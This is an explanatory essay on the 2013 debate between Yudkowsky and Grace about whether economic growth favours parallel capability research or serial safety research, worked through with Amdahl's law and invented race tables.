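# Does economic growth make research more parallel? More workers, more work per worker, and AI timelines

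## Serial work, parallel work and what growth adds

A growing economy can do more research each year by having more people work on a problem at the same time or by having each person get through more work over a career. The difference matters for problems that a large group cannot solve much faster than a small one. In June 2013, two writers on the future of artificial intelligence reached opposite conclusions about whether growth shifts research toward more workers or more work per worker.

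In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (12 June 2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that growth favours research that can be divided among many people. He put capability research (work on making AI more able, whether or not it is safe) in that class, and thought that safety research (work on making advanced AI do what its makers intend) depended more on insights that build on one another. He concluded that slower growth was probably good news. "FAI" stands for Friendly AI, the result he hoped for. He called the result he feared unfriendly AI, or UFAI.

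Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, replied on 24 June and granted his other assumptions for the sake of argument. She pointed out that unless the population grows too, economic growth means each person does more work in a lifetime, so one researcher can do in sequence what several would otherwise have split up. On her account, growth makes research less parallel and helps the kind of project Yudkowsky expected it to hurt.

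### Serial and parallel work

Ten teachers can mark 300 exam papers in about a tenth of the time that one teacher needs. Marking is parallel work, because people can divide it and do their parts at the same time. Learning mathematics up to calculus is serial work, because its steps must follow one another. A student needs arithmetic before algebra and algebra before calculus, so three students who each take one of these subjects will not get anybody to calculus in a third of the time. A quicker student can shorten this work, but extra people cannot.

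Many research projects combine serial and parallel work. To compute how heat spreads through a metal plate, a physicist lays a grid over the plate and works out the temperature at every point, one moment after another. A thousand processors can divide up the points, but they can't divide up the moments in the same way. As the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967) noted of such problems, the effect of neighbouring points on any one point depends on their values at an earlier time. In the laboratory, chemists can test thousands of compounds against a bacterium at once, but if they use the result of each experiment to design the next, they have to run those experiments in sequence.

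The serial depth of a project is the length of the longest chain of steps that have to come in order. A project can grow without getting deeper. For example, a finer grid on the metal plate adds a great deal of work to the calculation for each moment, but need not add any moments. A proof of only a few pages can be very deep if each lemma in it occurred to someone only after the one before.

### Two ways for an economy to grow

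Total output is the number of people multiplied by output per person. If a country's population grows by 50% and output per person stays the same, total output grows by 50%. It also grows by 50% if the population stays the same and each person produces 50% more. The growth figure is the same in both cases, although life and research in the country may have changed in quite different ways.

In economists' standard models, output can grow through more workers or more work per worker. Holden Karnofsky's essay *The Duplicator*, a thought experiment about a machine that copies people, draws on models in which total output depends on the amount of labour and capital. Copying the workforce raises output by adding labour, even if no copy works faster than the original.

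Real economies usually grow in both ways at once. The economist Scott Sumner's *The Great Stagnation in Australia* (2013) used figures, some of them projections, that showed Australia's population rising by about 16% and its output per person by about 6% from 2006 to 2013. Total output therefore grew by roughly 23%, mostly because there were more Australians. Over longer stretches of the past, population growth accounts for a larger share. For early human history, the economist Robin Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, measured growth in doublings of the population.

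A rich country with a steady population can still put more people on a research problem by moving them from other jobs. *Could AI accelerate economic growth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that around 20 million people worldwide work in research and development. It attributes the rise in the world's innovative effort over two thousand years to a larger population and to the larger fraction of it working on new technologies. So economy-wide growth in output per person may give a particular field more researchers, faster researchers, or neither. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that research is such a small part of world output that almost any other influence could outweigh the effect of growth on it, and Yudkowsky agreed.

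### How long a project takes

A short formula keeps the two kinds of growth apart:

time = (S + P/N) / v

S, the serial part of the project, is the number of years a researcher working at the starting speed would take to complete the chain of dependent steps. P, the parallel part, is measured in person-years, where a person-year is what one researcher does in one year at the starting level of productivity. N is the number of people working on the problem at once, and v is the speed of each person, which starts at 1. Adding people shrinks only the term P/N, while raising their speed shortens the time that both the serial and parallel parts take.

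A project with two years of serial work and twelve person-years of parallel work takes four researchers 2 + 12/4 = 5 years. Doubling the number of researchers shortens it to 3.5 years, while doubling the speed of the original four shortens it to 2.5. Both changes raise the team's capacity to eight person-years of work per calendar year, so a statistic of total research output would not distinguish them. In general, a project lasts S/v + P/(N × v) years, where S is serial work, P is parallel work, N is headcount and v is speed. The two changes have different effects because the serial part depends only on speed, while the parallel part depends on the team's total output, N × v.

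The formula descends from Amdahl's law in computing. In 1967, Amdahl argued that joining many processors together would speed up computers less than enthusiasts hoped. His main evidence was that what he called data management housekeeping had made up about 40% of executed instructions for about ten years and appeared to be sequential by nature. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. That would leave roughly a fifth to a seventh of the work sequential, so a machine with any number of processors could run at most five to seven times as fast as one that did everything in sequence.

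Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but John Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) gives the usual algebra. If s is the serial share of a program and p the parallel share, with s + p = 1, then N processors finish in a time of s + p/N, and no number of them can speed the program up by more than a factor of 1/s. The research formula is the same expression with the work measured in years and an extra variable, v, for speed. Amdahl also considered speed, and concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing became faster by very nearly as much.

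Gustafson disputed how widely Amdahl's law applies. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues had run three engineering and physics programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial share of these programs was between 0.4% and 0.8%, which by Amdahl's formula should have limited the gain to about 110 to 200 times. The measured gains were 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016 times. They were larger because the group measured the gain differently. Amdahl's formula gives the gain for a fixed amount of work. Gustafson observed that people with a bigger machine generally give it a bigger problem, with a finer grid or more detail, and let it run for as long as before. Nearly all the added work is parallel, so the serial share shrinks and the extra processors stay busy.

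Research can resemble either case. Physics has no fixed endpoint, and a world with more physicists takes on more physics, much as Gustafson's users took on larger simulations. A race to build one particular thing is closer to Amdahl's case, because the amount of work is fixed by what that thing requires, and what matters is how soon somebody finishes it. Yudkowsky and Grace were arguing about this sort of race, so the fixed-size version fits their dispute.

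The formula overstates the speedup from large teams because it assumes that the parallel part divides perfectly, with no time lost to coordination. Amdahl did not expect even processors to manage that. He estimated that two processors sharing memory would take about 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver about 1.8 times the performance. The formula also leaves out the time a newcomer needs to learn what a departing colleague knew, which matters to Grace's argument.

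### A race between two projects

Suppose that one group works on safety research and another on capability research, and that each has a definite goal.

| | Serial years (S) | Parallel person-years (P) | Headcount (N) | Speed (v) | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 20 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 20 + 100/10 = 30 years |
| Capability research | 5 | 2,500 | 100 | 1 | 5 + 2,500/100 = 30 years |

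These numbers are all invented. They are based on Yudkowsky's premise that safety research is the more serial of the two. Grace granted that premise, but it may be false. The numbers are also set so that the two projects would otherwise finish at the same time, which means anything that helps one more than the other decides which finishes first.

Both projects take thirty years, but safety research spends more of that time on serial work. It would take one person 120 years, and 20 of its thirty calendar years go to steps that have to be done in order. Capability research would take one person 2,505 years, and its hundred researchers spend only five of their thirty years on the serial part. In Amdahl's terms, the serial share of the safety work is one-sixth, so even an unlimited number of people could finish it only six times as fast as one person. That limit is within the range Amdahl gave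 for the computers of 1967. The serial share of the capability work is about 0.2%, lower than in any of Gustafson's three programs, so the limit on its speedup is about 500 times.

Yudkowsky and Grace both cared about which project finishes first. Yudkowsky thought that the prospects for a good outcome depended largely on a race between Friendly and unfriendly AI. A theory of how to give a powerful AI the right goals might be extremely valuable a year before an AI with the wrong goals arrives, but useless a year after. He wrote that he would rather see unfriendly AI arrive in 2055 than in 2035, but he wanted the extra time so that safety research could finish first. Grace adopted this framing along with his other assumptions, and claimed that growth helps projects that do not divide well among workers relative to projects that do.

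Economic growth can bring AI much sooner without changing which kind arrives first. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, gave an example with made-up numbers in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI takes 2,000, and the world puts 10 units a year into the first and 1 into the second. Without economic growth, unfriendly AI is 100 years away. If growth raises both efforts by 5% a year, it is about 35 years away. Wei Dai worried that this leaves less time for something to happen that would change the course of events. Unfriendly AI still arrives first in both cases, because Friendly AI would take 2,000 years without growth and more than 90 with it. His example includes no serial work, and growth multiplies both efforts equally. Growth can reverse the order by itself only if it shortens one project by a larger factor than the other.

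## The argument that growth favours research that can be split up

Yudkowsky thought that growth would shorten capability research by a larger factor than safety research, though he wished it were otherwise. He had grown up taking it for granted that economic growth was a very large part of human welfare, and he still considered that an excellent first approximation for a future of steady technological progress. His worry applies to a future in which almost everything depends on the goals of the first very powerful AI. He argued roughly as follows:

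1. Whether the future goes well depends mainly on whether safety research or capability research finishes first.
2. Safety research has more serial depth.
3. Capability researchers can put a working AI together from many separate pieces, and they gain more from raw computing power.
4. Economic growth puts more resources into both kinds of research.
5. Faster growth therefore helps capability research more, and slower growth gives safety research a better chance of finishing in time.

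The serial work Yudkowsky had in mind was largely mathematical. An AI that rewrites its own program could end up with different goals, so he wanted a theory of stable self-improvement, which would explain how an AI can rewrite itself and keep its goals. He thought the long chain of research needed for this theory was the most likely reason for failure, followed by the goal transfer problem, which is how to get the right goals into the AI at all.

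Someone who only wants a powerful AI can do without such a theory. The commenter knb argued under Yudkowsky's post that the builder of a Friendly AI has to understand the whole system well enough to know that it will keep its original values, so its code would probably be fairly clean and simple. A tangle of different systems, like the human brain, might work even if nobody understood it, and many teams can each add a piece to it. Yudkowsky described safety research as mostly a matter of serial depth and capability research as mostly a matter of "cumulative parallel volume". He based this on his own picture of the two kinds of work, and put the odds that he was right at between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

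### More researchers

Yudkowsky asked readers to compare worlds whose economies grow at 1% and 4% a year. He guessed that the slower world had the better chance, because more serial thought could happen there before the deadline. He did not explain in the post why research would be more parallel in a richer world. The closest he came was a comment that a wealthier planet would have more AI researchers, other things being equal. He gave odds of 10 to 1 or better that growth affects AI work in this way.

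Growth therefore enters his argument as a rise in headcount. The invented race starts with 10 people in safety research and 100 in capability research. If both headcounts change by the same factor and everyone keeps working at the original speed, the finishing times are:

| Headcount | Safety research | Capability research | Who finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 20 + 100/5 = 40 years | 5 + 2,500/50 = 55 years | Safety, by 15 years |
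| Unchanged | 20 + 100/10 = 30 years | 5 + 2,500/100 = 30 years | A tie |
| Double | 20 + 100/20 = 25 years | 5 + 2,500/200 = 17.5 years | Capability, by 7.5 years |

Doubling the number of researchers halves the time each project spends on parallel work. Capability research saves 12.5 of its 25 years of parallel work, while safety research saves only 5 of its 10. With half as many researchers, both kinds of AI take longer to arrive, but safe AI arrives first. After a doubling, adding any number of researchers to the safety project would not let it finish in time, because its serial work alone takes 20 years.

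Real growth is more gradual than that. An economy that grows at 4% a year doubles in about 18 years, and one that grows at 1% takes about 70. The number of AI researchers also need not follow the size of the economy. One commenter, jimrandomh, thought top programmers were the scarce input and that growth did not straightforwardly produce more of them. A strong economy gives them more freedom to turn down trivial jobs, such as getting people to click on advertisements, but also lets them retire earlier, and he could not tell which effect was stronger. Another commenter, Kawoomba, imagined a cold war between China and the United States that slowed economic growth but greatly sped up research with military uses.

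Yudkowsky's argument depends on faster growth coming from more workers. He asks whether safety research would be in a better or worse position if the world had reached its 2013 level of development ten years sooner, in 2003. If people in that world thought no faster than we do, they had ten fewer years for serial thought and must have made up the difference by having more people at work. Yudkowsky reasoned this way when he wrote that, with faster growth, the world would reach any given level of science with relatively more parallel work and less serial work behind it. But if each person also worked faster, the ninety years to 2003 could have included as much serial thought as our hundred years to 2013. His remark that a wealthier planet has more AI researchers does not rule this out.

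### More computing power

Growth could favour capability research even if it added no researchers. A richer world can buy more computers, and Yudkowsky thought that brute-force computing power probably helped capability research more than safety research. Knb argued in support that massive processing power may let people get a system to work without understanding it, and that a project that needs that much power is probably not building something provably safe.

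In the race, computers that take over some of the parallel work reduce P, the amount left for people. Suppose they take over a fifth of the parallel work in capability research and none in safety research. Capability research then has 2,000 person-years left for its hundred people and takes 5 + 20 = 25 years, while safety research still takes 30. If computers also took over a fifth of the parallel work in safety research, it would take 20 + 80/10 = 28 years and still finish after capability research. The one-fifth is made up, but capability research finishes first in both examples without either project hiring more people or its workers getting faster.

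Yudkowsky recalled his relief on realising that chips were no longer getting faster at serial work at the old rate. He was much surer that this was good news than that economic stagnation was. One commenter asked him about a world in which Moore's Law, the regular fall in the cost of each component on a chip, ran at only 4–5% a year. He answered that such a world would have a much higher chance of survival. Its first AIs would have much weaker hardware and need much better algorithms, and people would have a much better chance of raising human intelligence before they built AI.

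Jimrandomh doubted that slower growth would slow Moore's Law much. He argued that chip research already had so much money that it had probably used up the gains from parallel work. The remaining work was serial, and a change in the growth rate would hardly affect it. He was more convinced that chip research was serial than that safety research was. If he was right, a slower economy could give capability researchers extra years of better chips. But his argument is about the price of a chip, and a richer world can buy more chips at any given price.

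Economy-wide growth may be a poor guide to computing power. Under Yudkowsky's post, the commenter Dr_Manhattan cited the investor Peter Thiel's view that the computer industry was the exception to the "Great Stagnation", the long economic slowdown that Yudkowsky's argument implied was good news. Yudkowsky told jimrandomh that the volume of parallel research would matter even if Moore's Law stayed constant. That reply doesn't defend the argument about computing power and relies instead on the number of researchers.

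### Growth also pays for safety research

In the post, Yudkowsky answered the objection that a richer world would also have more money for safety research. He agreed that growth would give more money to effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers), and that some of it would reach safety research. But growth would also bring more money to AI research in general, most of which he counted as capability research. Similarly, a richer world might produce more geniuses, and some of them would work on safety, but others would work on capability, where he thought extra people were more useful.

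He treated technology for raising human intelligence in a similar way. Growth might bring it sooner but would also speed up capability research. Safety researchers might then get less done before the technology arrived, and have less time to use it afterwards. He warned that it is easy to make a bad argument for growth by picking out one good effect and forgetting the earlier deadline.

Yudkowsky's answers work best if growth raises both efforts in about the same proportion. The commenter owencb doubted that it would. He was inclined to think that a more prosperous society puts a larger share of its people into work that is a luxury in the short term, such as safety research, whereas AI research in general is more likely to attract funding for its quick economic benefits.

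For safety research to finish the race at the same time as capability research, its headcount would have to grow by a much larger proportion. If growth adds 20% to the capability headcount, the capability project takes about 25.8 years. Safety research would need about 17 people to finish in that time, some 70% more than its original ten. Such a large proportional increase is easier in a tiny field than in a large one, and safety research was tiny in 2013. Rob Bensinger, another commenter, thought that even a small absolute increase in safety research's money or talent could matter more than a relatively large change in the rest of AI research.

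The quality of researchers also complicates the argument. James Miller suggested that genetic engineering might produce a generation of extremely intelligent people who would dominate AI development about thirty years later, and that slower growth would leave time for them to grow up. Yudkowsky replied that smarter researchers probably help safety research more than capability research, and that the two differ even more in this respect than in serial depth. If he is right, growth that made researchers better, perhaps through education, could help safety research.

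Yudkowsky had another reason to want more time, which does not depend on parallel work. He expected much of the help for safety research to come from effective altruists and the rationalist movement around his writing, and he believed that this movement was growing faster than the economy. If AI arrived later, the movement would have more time to grow. Owencb called this the strongest argument that growth might be harmful, but pointed out that the movement might also grow faster in a faster economy. He guessed that the movement would speed up proportionally less than the economy. If so, a slower economy would still leave the movement larger by the time AI arrives.

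Yudkowsky did not propose slowing the economy down. In a note added to the post, he wrote that deliberate attempts to do so would probably have very small effects and that many would be risky. He wanted to know whether a good person should take or avoid opportunities to help growth along. He had some ideas for raising a country's growth, such as a road network used only by robotic electric cars, but felt inhibited about promoting anything that would leave everyone worse off if it succeeded. He made an exception for most new companies whose founders give a noticeable share of the proceeds to effective altruism, because each company's gifts would be a much larger fraction of the funding for safety research than the company was of world growth.

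### How likely and how large

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought the effect was too small to matter. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, he listed five claims that would all have to be true. He did not see how anyone could defend a probability above one-half for any of them, and he put the probability that all five were true at less than 1%. Yudkowsky went through the list and gave his own odds.

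| Christiano's claim | Yudkowsky's reply |
|---|---|
| Future welfare depends above all on which kind of AI people build | 5 to 1 or 10 to 1 in favour |
| This will happen quite soon, and relevant work is already under way | Not needed, since even 80 years might be too short |
| The result depends mainly on whether a theory of stable goals is ready | 2 to 1 to 4 to 1 in favour, taken together with the next claim |
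| Compared with capability research, the main difficulty of that theory is its serial depth | Part of the previous claim |
| A 1% boost to the economy this year has a real effect on how parallel AI research is | 10 to 1 or better, if the first claim is true |

Christiano also guessed how much harm growth would do if all five claims were true. A lasting 1% increase in productivity might make the future 0.1% worse, and each year of such an increase might make it 0.002% worse. A 1% chance of that yearly harm is an expected harm of 0.00002%. He thought growth also lowered the risk of war, and that this benefit alone was several orders of magnitude larger.

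Yudkowsky objected that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting one route to it into many steps and leaving out the other routes. Before the moon landings, for example, someone could have listed many supposed prerequisites, some of which would have turned out to be unnecessary. He thought Christiano had done this by counting the need for a theory of stable goals and the serial depth of that theory as two separate claims. Multiplying Yudkowsky's own odds gives a probability of roughly 50% to 70%, at least fifty times Christiano's figure.

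Psychologists had studied a related mistake, but their results did not settle the matter. Chris Hallquist, who reviewed the research in the comments, cited a 1994 paper in which Tversky and Koehler found that people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than from "natural causes". Physicians at Stanford made the same kind of error about a hypothetical patient. In these experiments, listing more possible causes raised people's estimates, whereas Yudkowsky worried that listing more requirements would lower them. Hallquist found a closer experiment, on how heavily people wanted to punish a polluting oil refinery, but judged that it did not test Yudkowsky's point either.

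Christiano denied that he had committed a fallacy. He argued that Yudkowsky had described one specific route to a worse future, which could fail to happen in many ways. Past events look improbable when split into steps, he wrote, because most of them were improbable beforehand, just as any winning lottery number was. He would take such detailed forecasts more seriously from people with a record of successful ones, but he knew of nobody with a reasonably good record who held Yudkowsky's view.

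Christiano also thought that Yudkowsky had assumed one picture of AI research among many. There might be two approaches to AI, one safe and one dangerous, and only chance determines which one people try. Or there might be several approaches that people can tell apart only by thinking about them in advance. Christiano argued that having more people work at once does no harm in most of these cases and helps in some. He compared the problem to building a dam. Engineers should understand a dam before they build it, but he thought it would be ridiculous to conclude that hiring more engineers makes a botched dam more likely. The comparison is less reassuring if a rival can start building before the careful engineers have finished, as Yudkowsky feared.

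Their disagreement about probability makes little difference to the size of the effect. If Christiano's yearly harm of 0.002% is about right, a 50% chance of it is 0.001%, or one part in a hundred thousand. In the invented race, a lasting 1% increase in both headcounts puts capability research ahead by about 54 days after thirty years of work, which changes the winner only if the race was already that close. If the gap between the two finishing dates were equally likely to be anything up to 15 years in either direction, 54 days would change the winner about 0.5% of the time. That is five times Christiano's guess for the harm of a lasting 1% increase, but still small.

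Yudkowsky agreed that a small enough change in how parallel AI research is would matter less than the difference between war and peace, but said the question was whether growth helps or harms on balance, not how large the effect was. Christiano agreed that his own calculation showed only that the effect was tiny. He wrote that the effect could still settle the question if there were literally nothing else going on.

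Christiano also doubted the sign of the effect because of timing. He thought economic progress in 1600 or 1800 surely had more important effects on the future than changing how many people would one day work on AI at once. He then imagined a million knowledge workers who arrive this year and leave the next. He thought it was far from obvious that they would make the relevant AI research more parallel, unless much of that research took place while they were here.

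The million workers are a pure increase in headcount, so the example should favour Yudkowsky's argument. In the invented race, doubling both teams for one year saves a year for a project doing parallel work at the time, but no time for one doing serial work. Capability research is more likely to benefit, because it spends 25 of its 30 years on parallel work, compared with 10 years for safety research. But if the extra workers come and go before either project begins, they don't shorten either one directly. There are no more researchers later than there would have been anyway, though they inherit whatever the extra workers built. So even growth in headcount has the effect Yudkowsky described only if the extra people are there while the AI research is going on.

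Yudkowsky eventually reduced his argument to two premises. The first is that growth increases the resources for both safety and capability research. The second is that the case for safety research being easier to divide among workers is weaker than the case for capability research being easier to divide. Anyone who disagreed would have to find an opposing effect of growth that did not rest on an even longer chain of guesses. He admitted that he might be wrong here, since growth seemed likely to have many good effects and some combination of them might outweigh the one he had described.

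Christiano suggested several ways growth might help. Better education and public debate might lead somebody to delay running a dangerous AI, or help researchers notice that a method was unsafe. He also argued that growth speeds up what people are trying to do but not processes such as ageing. Yudkowsky replied that growth would bring the decision about the dangerous AI sooner, with less serial thought behind it. They also disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration as AI systems improve AI systems, would happen inside a single project and leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky expected this, while Christiano considered it fairly unlikely, and Yudkowsky thought they would not resolve the point in a comment thread.

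Even if both of Yudkowsky's premises are true, they don't determine whether faster growth helps or hurts safety research. More resources could mean more researchers, more computers, or more work from each researcher. If they mean more researchers at work during the race, the race comes out as he feared, and more computers could have the same result. His conclusion depends on which form the extra resources take, but he didn't specify this in the shorter version. He wrote that he and Wei Dai had both thought faster growth was obviously bad for safety research, and that the debate had made them both question this but not yet reject it.

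## The reply that growth gives each researcher more work

Grace replied that, unless the population also grows, the extra resources mostly mean more work from each researcher. She saw no obvious reason for the number of AI researchers at any one time to change much. She expected each of them to do more before someone else took over, making research in a given area less parallel.

Grace's examples were robotic cars and more efficient coffee lids. People, including researchers, have more time for other things when they no longer have to drive to work or fiddle with a lid. Yudkowsky had written that growth seemed to speed up time. Grace thought it was more like slowing time down, because people can fit more into each year. Yudkowsky had felt inhibited about promoting a network of robotic cars, but by Grace's argument the cars would also have given him more hours for safety research.

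If output per person grows by 1% a year, a 30-year career contains about 35 years of work at the starting level of productivity. At 4% a year, it contains about 57. By retirement, a researcher in the faster-growing economy has in effect worked 22 years longer, and has spent those extra years building on what they already knew.

Grace gave two reasons why growth might still seem to speed up time. People may imagine that it makes everybody else faster and overlook that it does the same for them. Or they may think that it speeds up some activities but not other important ones, such as thinking and preparing. She thought the second could be true but wasn't obvious, and she considered it a different argument from Yudkowsky's.

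This oversight is easy to make when counting the extra time in calendar years. Yudkowsky preferred that unfriendly AI arrive in 2055 rather than 2035, which from 2013 meant 42 years of preparation instead of 22. But if the later date came about because everyone, including safety researchers, worked at 52% of the speed, the 42 years would contain only as much research as the 22. The commenter mwengler objected similarly under Yudkowsky's post that a slower economy only delays whichever result was coming if it leaves the proportions of work unchanged. He wrote that to get a better chance of Friendly AI, one would have to assume that the rest of humanity slowed down and Yudkowsky did not.

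### When everyone works faster

Grace's claim is about relative advantage, and speeding up every researcher gives neither project an advantage in the invented race. Doubling everyone's speed shortens both projects from 30 years to 15. The table compares this with doubling the number of researchers, and with having half as many researchers work twice as fast.

| Change | Safety research | Capability research | Who finishes first |
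|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 years | 30 years | A tie |
| Twice the researchers | 25 years | 17.5 years | Capability, by 7.5 years |
| Twice the speed | 15 years | 15 years | A tie |
| Twice the speed, half the researchers | 20 years | 27.5 years | Safety, by 7.5 years |

An even speed-up, like the equal growth in Wei Dai's example, does not change which project finishes first. If safety research were going to take 32 years and capability research 30, doubling the speed of both would make safety research one year late instead of two. Gradual growth has the same effect. If each researcher's speed grows by 1% a year, both projects take about 26 years, and at 4% a year both take about 20. Christiano (2013) had argued in *How useful is “Progress”?* that faster progress changes how soon we reach an outcome but not which outcome we reach, and that the world is not much better for it unless people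 are in a rush for some other reason.

This is enough to answer Yudkowsky, who needed growth to help capability research more, but it doesn't establish Grace's stronger conclusion that growth helps serial work more. Doubling speed looks good for safety research only when compared with doubling headcount.

In the last row of the table, growth favours the serial project. Half as many people work twice as fast, so fewer people produce the same total output. Another commenter, Vaniver, suggested a thought experiment with the same structure: would you rather have two of you for six months and then nobody for six months, or one of you for a year? The first option is better for parallel work and the second for serial work. But Grace expected a richer world to have about the same number of AI researchers, not half as many, and that case ends in a tie.

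Christiano had called Yudkowsky's whole effect tiny, but he thought Grace was right about its direction. He noticed that "parallel" could refer to how many people work on AI at a given time, which growth in work per person leaves basically unchanged, or to how many people work on the project over its whole course. The safety project in the race contains 120 person-years of work, which would fill four 30-year careers at the starting speed but only two at double speed. Each researcher then does a larger share of the work, which Christiano considered a significant gain if projects that depend on insight benefit from having fewer contributors. He was not sure that they benefit much from either kind of change.

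He also conceded that a richer economy would move a few people from other jobs into AI. Even a small shift can matter more than an equal speed-up for every researcher, because the speed-up doesn't change which project finishes first. If every researcher became 10% faster and both projects hired 2% more people, capability research would finish about three months before safety research. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's conclusion would follow only if safety research were several times more sensitive to how many people work at once than to how many people share the project.

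When somebody posted Grace's argument under Yudkowsky's article, Yudkowsky replied that he expected Christiano to disagree with it. The commenter Paul Crowley then reported that he had discussed it with both of them the day before, and that Christiano seemed to find the argument strong. Yudkowsky answered that he was beginning to wonder whether they were "wildly at skew angles".

### Fewer handovers

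Grace's case for a relative gain depends on departing researchers being replaced by people who start off, in her words, "again ignorant". The formula for the race leaves out the time those people need to learn.

Suppose a problem takes 60 years of serial work. A researcher has 30 productive years, and a successor needs 10 years to learn what the first one knew. The first researcher does half the work, and the second spends 10 years catching up before doing the other half, so the problem takes 70 years to solve. If researchers worked twice as fast, one person could solve it in 30 years and nobody would have to catch up. The problem would be solved 2.3 times as fast, although each person is only twice as fast.

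The extra gain appears only when growth removes a handover. At one and a half times the original speed, the chain still takes 40 years of work, too much for one career. If the successor also learns one and a half times as fast, the total is about 47 years and the gain is exactly 1.5. But the gain could be smaller, because the first researcher now leaves behind results that would have taken 45 years at the original speed, instead of 30, and the successor has 50% more to learn. If learning therefore still takes 10 years, the total is 50 years and the gain is only 1.4.

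A good apprenticeship would greatly reduce the time lost in handovers. If the successor studies beside the first researcher for the last ten years of their career, the chain takes 60 years at the original speed and 30 years at double the speed, so no relative gain is left. Grace's argument is therefore strongest for knowledge that people can't easily write down or teach while they work, and for fields so small that nobody is in training when a researcher leaves.

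The longest chain in the invented race takes 20 years, which fits into one career, so handovers don't necessarily affect the result. They do if the researchers are already partway through their careers. Suppose the one person who understands the safety problem has 15 productive years left, and no successor starts learning until that person retires. That person does 15 years of the serial work, a successor takes 10 years to catch up and five to finish it, and the parallel work takes another 10. Safety research then takes 40 years and finishes ten years after capability research. At double speed, the same person finishes the serial work in 10 years, before retiring, and the parallel work takes five more. Both projects finish in 15 years, so growth turns a loss for safety research into a tie without any change in headcount.

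I assumed that capability research loses nothing to handovers, which is generous to Grace. Capability researchers retire too, and their replacements also have to learn. Suppose a researcher whose work has no serial part spends the first 10 years of a 40-year career learning. At the starting speed, the researcher does 30 years of useful work. At double speed, learning takes five years and the remaining 35 produce 70 years' worth of work, which is also a gain of 2.3 times. So losing fewer years to learning can help parallel work as much as serial work.

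The field that takes longer to learn has the advantage. If a newcomer to capability research needs only two years to master one small piece of a system, the same calculation gives a gain of about 2.05. This fits Yudkowsky's picture, in which many teams add separate pieces and safety researchers need to understand the whole. A deep chain of insights may well take a long time to learn, because a newcomer needs the earlier steps to find the next one. But a large, badly documented computer program can also take years to learn, even if hundreds of people can work on it at once.

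The argument that growth lengthens effective careers also assumes that people work for as many years as before. The commenter jimrandomh pointed out that a strong economy lets top programmers retire earlier. If researchers become twice as productive but retire after 15 years, each does no more work in a lifetime than before, and the 60-year chain needs a handover again.

### When growth speeds up only part of the work

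Grace's second exception damages her conclusion more than the first does. Besides thinking, researchers write programs, run experiments, look up results, apply for money and travel to meetings. If growth speeds up some of these activities but not others, two projects with the same headcount can gain by different amounts.

Let a be the share of a project's original time that goes to activities whose speed growth doubles. Those activities now take half as long, and the rest take as long as before. The project speeds up by a factor of

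1 / ((1 − a) + a/2)

Suppose that growth doubles the speed of 40% of the work in safety research and 80% of the work in capability research. Safety research then speeds up by a factor of 1.25 and takes 24 years instead of 30, while capability research speeds up by a factor of about 1.67 and takes 18 years instead of 30. Capability research finishes six years earlier, as Yudkowsky feared, even with no additional researchers.

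The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, with faster tools in place of extra processors. Even if the accelerated activities took no time at all, safety research would still need 18 years for the other 60% of its work, while capability research would need only six. More growth of the same kind widens the gap from six years to twelve as the time spent on the accelerated activities falls to zero.

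The shares are invented, and if they were reversed, safety research would finish first by six years. A project can be more serial than another and still have the larger share of work that growth speeds up. A mathematician may have to prove lemmas one after another, yet work much faster with software that checks each one in seconds. A hundred interviewers can work at the same time, but each conversation still takes an hour. To revive Yudkowsky's conclusion in this way, one would have to show that safety research contains more of the work that stays slow. His premise about serial depth is not enough to show that, which is why Grace called this another argument.

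It is plausible, though, because thinking may be the work that stays slow. Both of Grace's examples save time on chores, which take up only part of the day. A researcher might think hard for five hours a day and lose two hours to driving and housework. If growth removed all of the driving and housework, and all the freed time went into research, the researcher would think for seven hours, a gain of 40%. Output per person grows by about that much in 17 years at 2% a year. After that, any further gains would have to come from somewhere other than chores.

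Growth can help thinking in other ways. Better schools can teach people faster, and a computer can immediately show that a conjecture is false when a researcher might have spent a month trying to prove it. But somebody still has to understand why it failed and come up with a better one. As tools speed up the other steps, this one takes up a larger share of the total time. In the safety project above, the share of work that tools don't speed up rises from 60% to 75%.

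In *AI*, an essay on how AI differs from earlier technologies, Grace (2026) observed that useful cognitive labour had until recently come from human brains, which made it slow to scale up. This gives some support to the exception she mentioned in 2013, because a factory owner can replace a machine with one that runs twice as fast, but nobody could do that with a researcher's brain. However, her 2026 remark is about the total supply of thinking, which also depends on the number of people. It doesn't measure how much faster one person with better tools can solve a hard problem.

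Faster tools may even take time away from thinking. Harford (2026), in *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, described technologies that enormously increased a narrow measure of productivity but distracted people from what they were supposed to be doing and gave them more undone tasks to feel guilty about. He saw the same pattern in findings from ethnographers at the University of California, Berkeley, who had studied workers with AI tools. The workers took on other people's responsibilities, did more things at once, and did small pieces of work during what had been breaks.

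As Grace describes, each of these workers did work that several people would previously have shared. But they did not get longer stretches of uninterrupted thought on one problem. A researcher who now makes her own slides, manages her own data and writes her own press releases does more work, but may have less time for the chain of insights her project depends on. Harford's examples don't establish that this happens in research, but they do show how output per worker could rise while the serial part of a project went no faster.

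If thinking stays slow, Grace's gain from fewer handovers also shrinks. If growth doubles the speed of only 40% of the 60-year chain, the work still takes 48 years, which is longer than one career, so the project still needs a successor. Learning what a predecessor knew is mostly thinking, and if that still takes 10 years, the total falls from 70 years to 58. The whole project speeds up by a factor of 1.21, slightly less than the 1.25 that each researcher gains at the work itself.

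How much this matters depends on whether slow thinking holds up the rest of the project. Restrepo (2025) draws a similar distinction for whole economies in *We Won't be Missed*, calling work "bottleneck" work if growth cannot continue unhindered without it and "supplementary" work if it can. A theory of stable goals would be a bottleneck for Friendly AI as Yudkowsky imagined it, because no amount of other work would replace it. In Restrepo's model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, but the model describes a world where AI can already do every economically valuable job. Yudkowsky and Grace were arguing about research before that point, when people would have to do the thinking.

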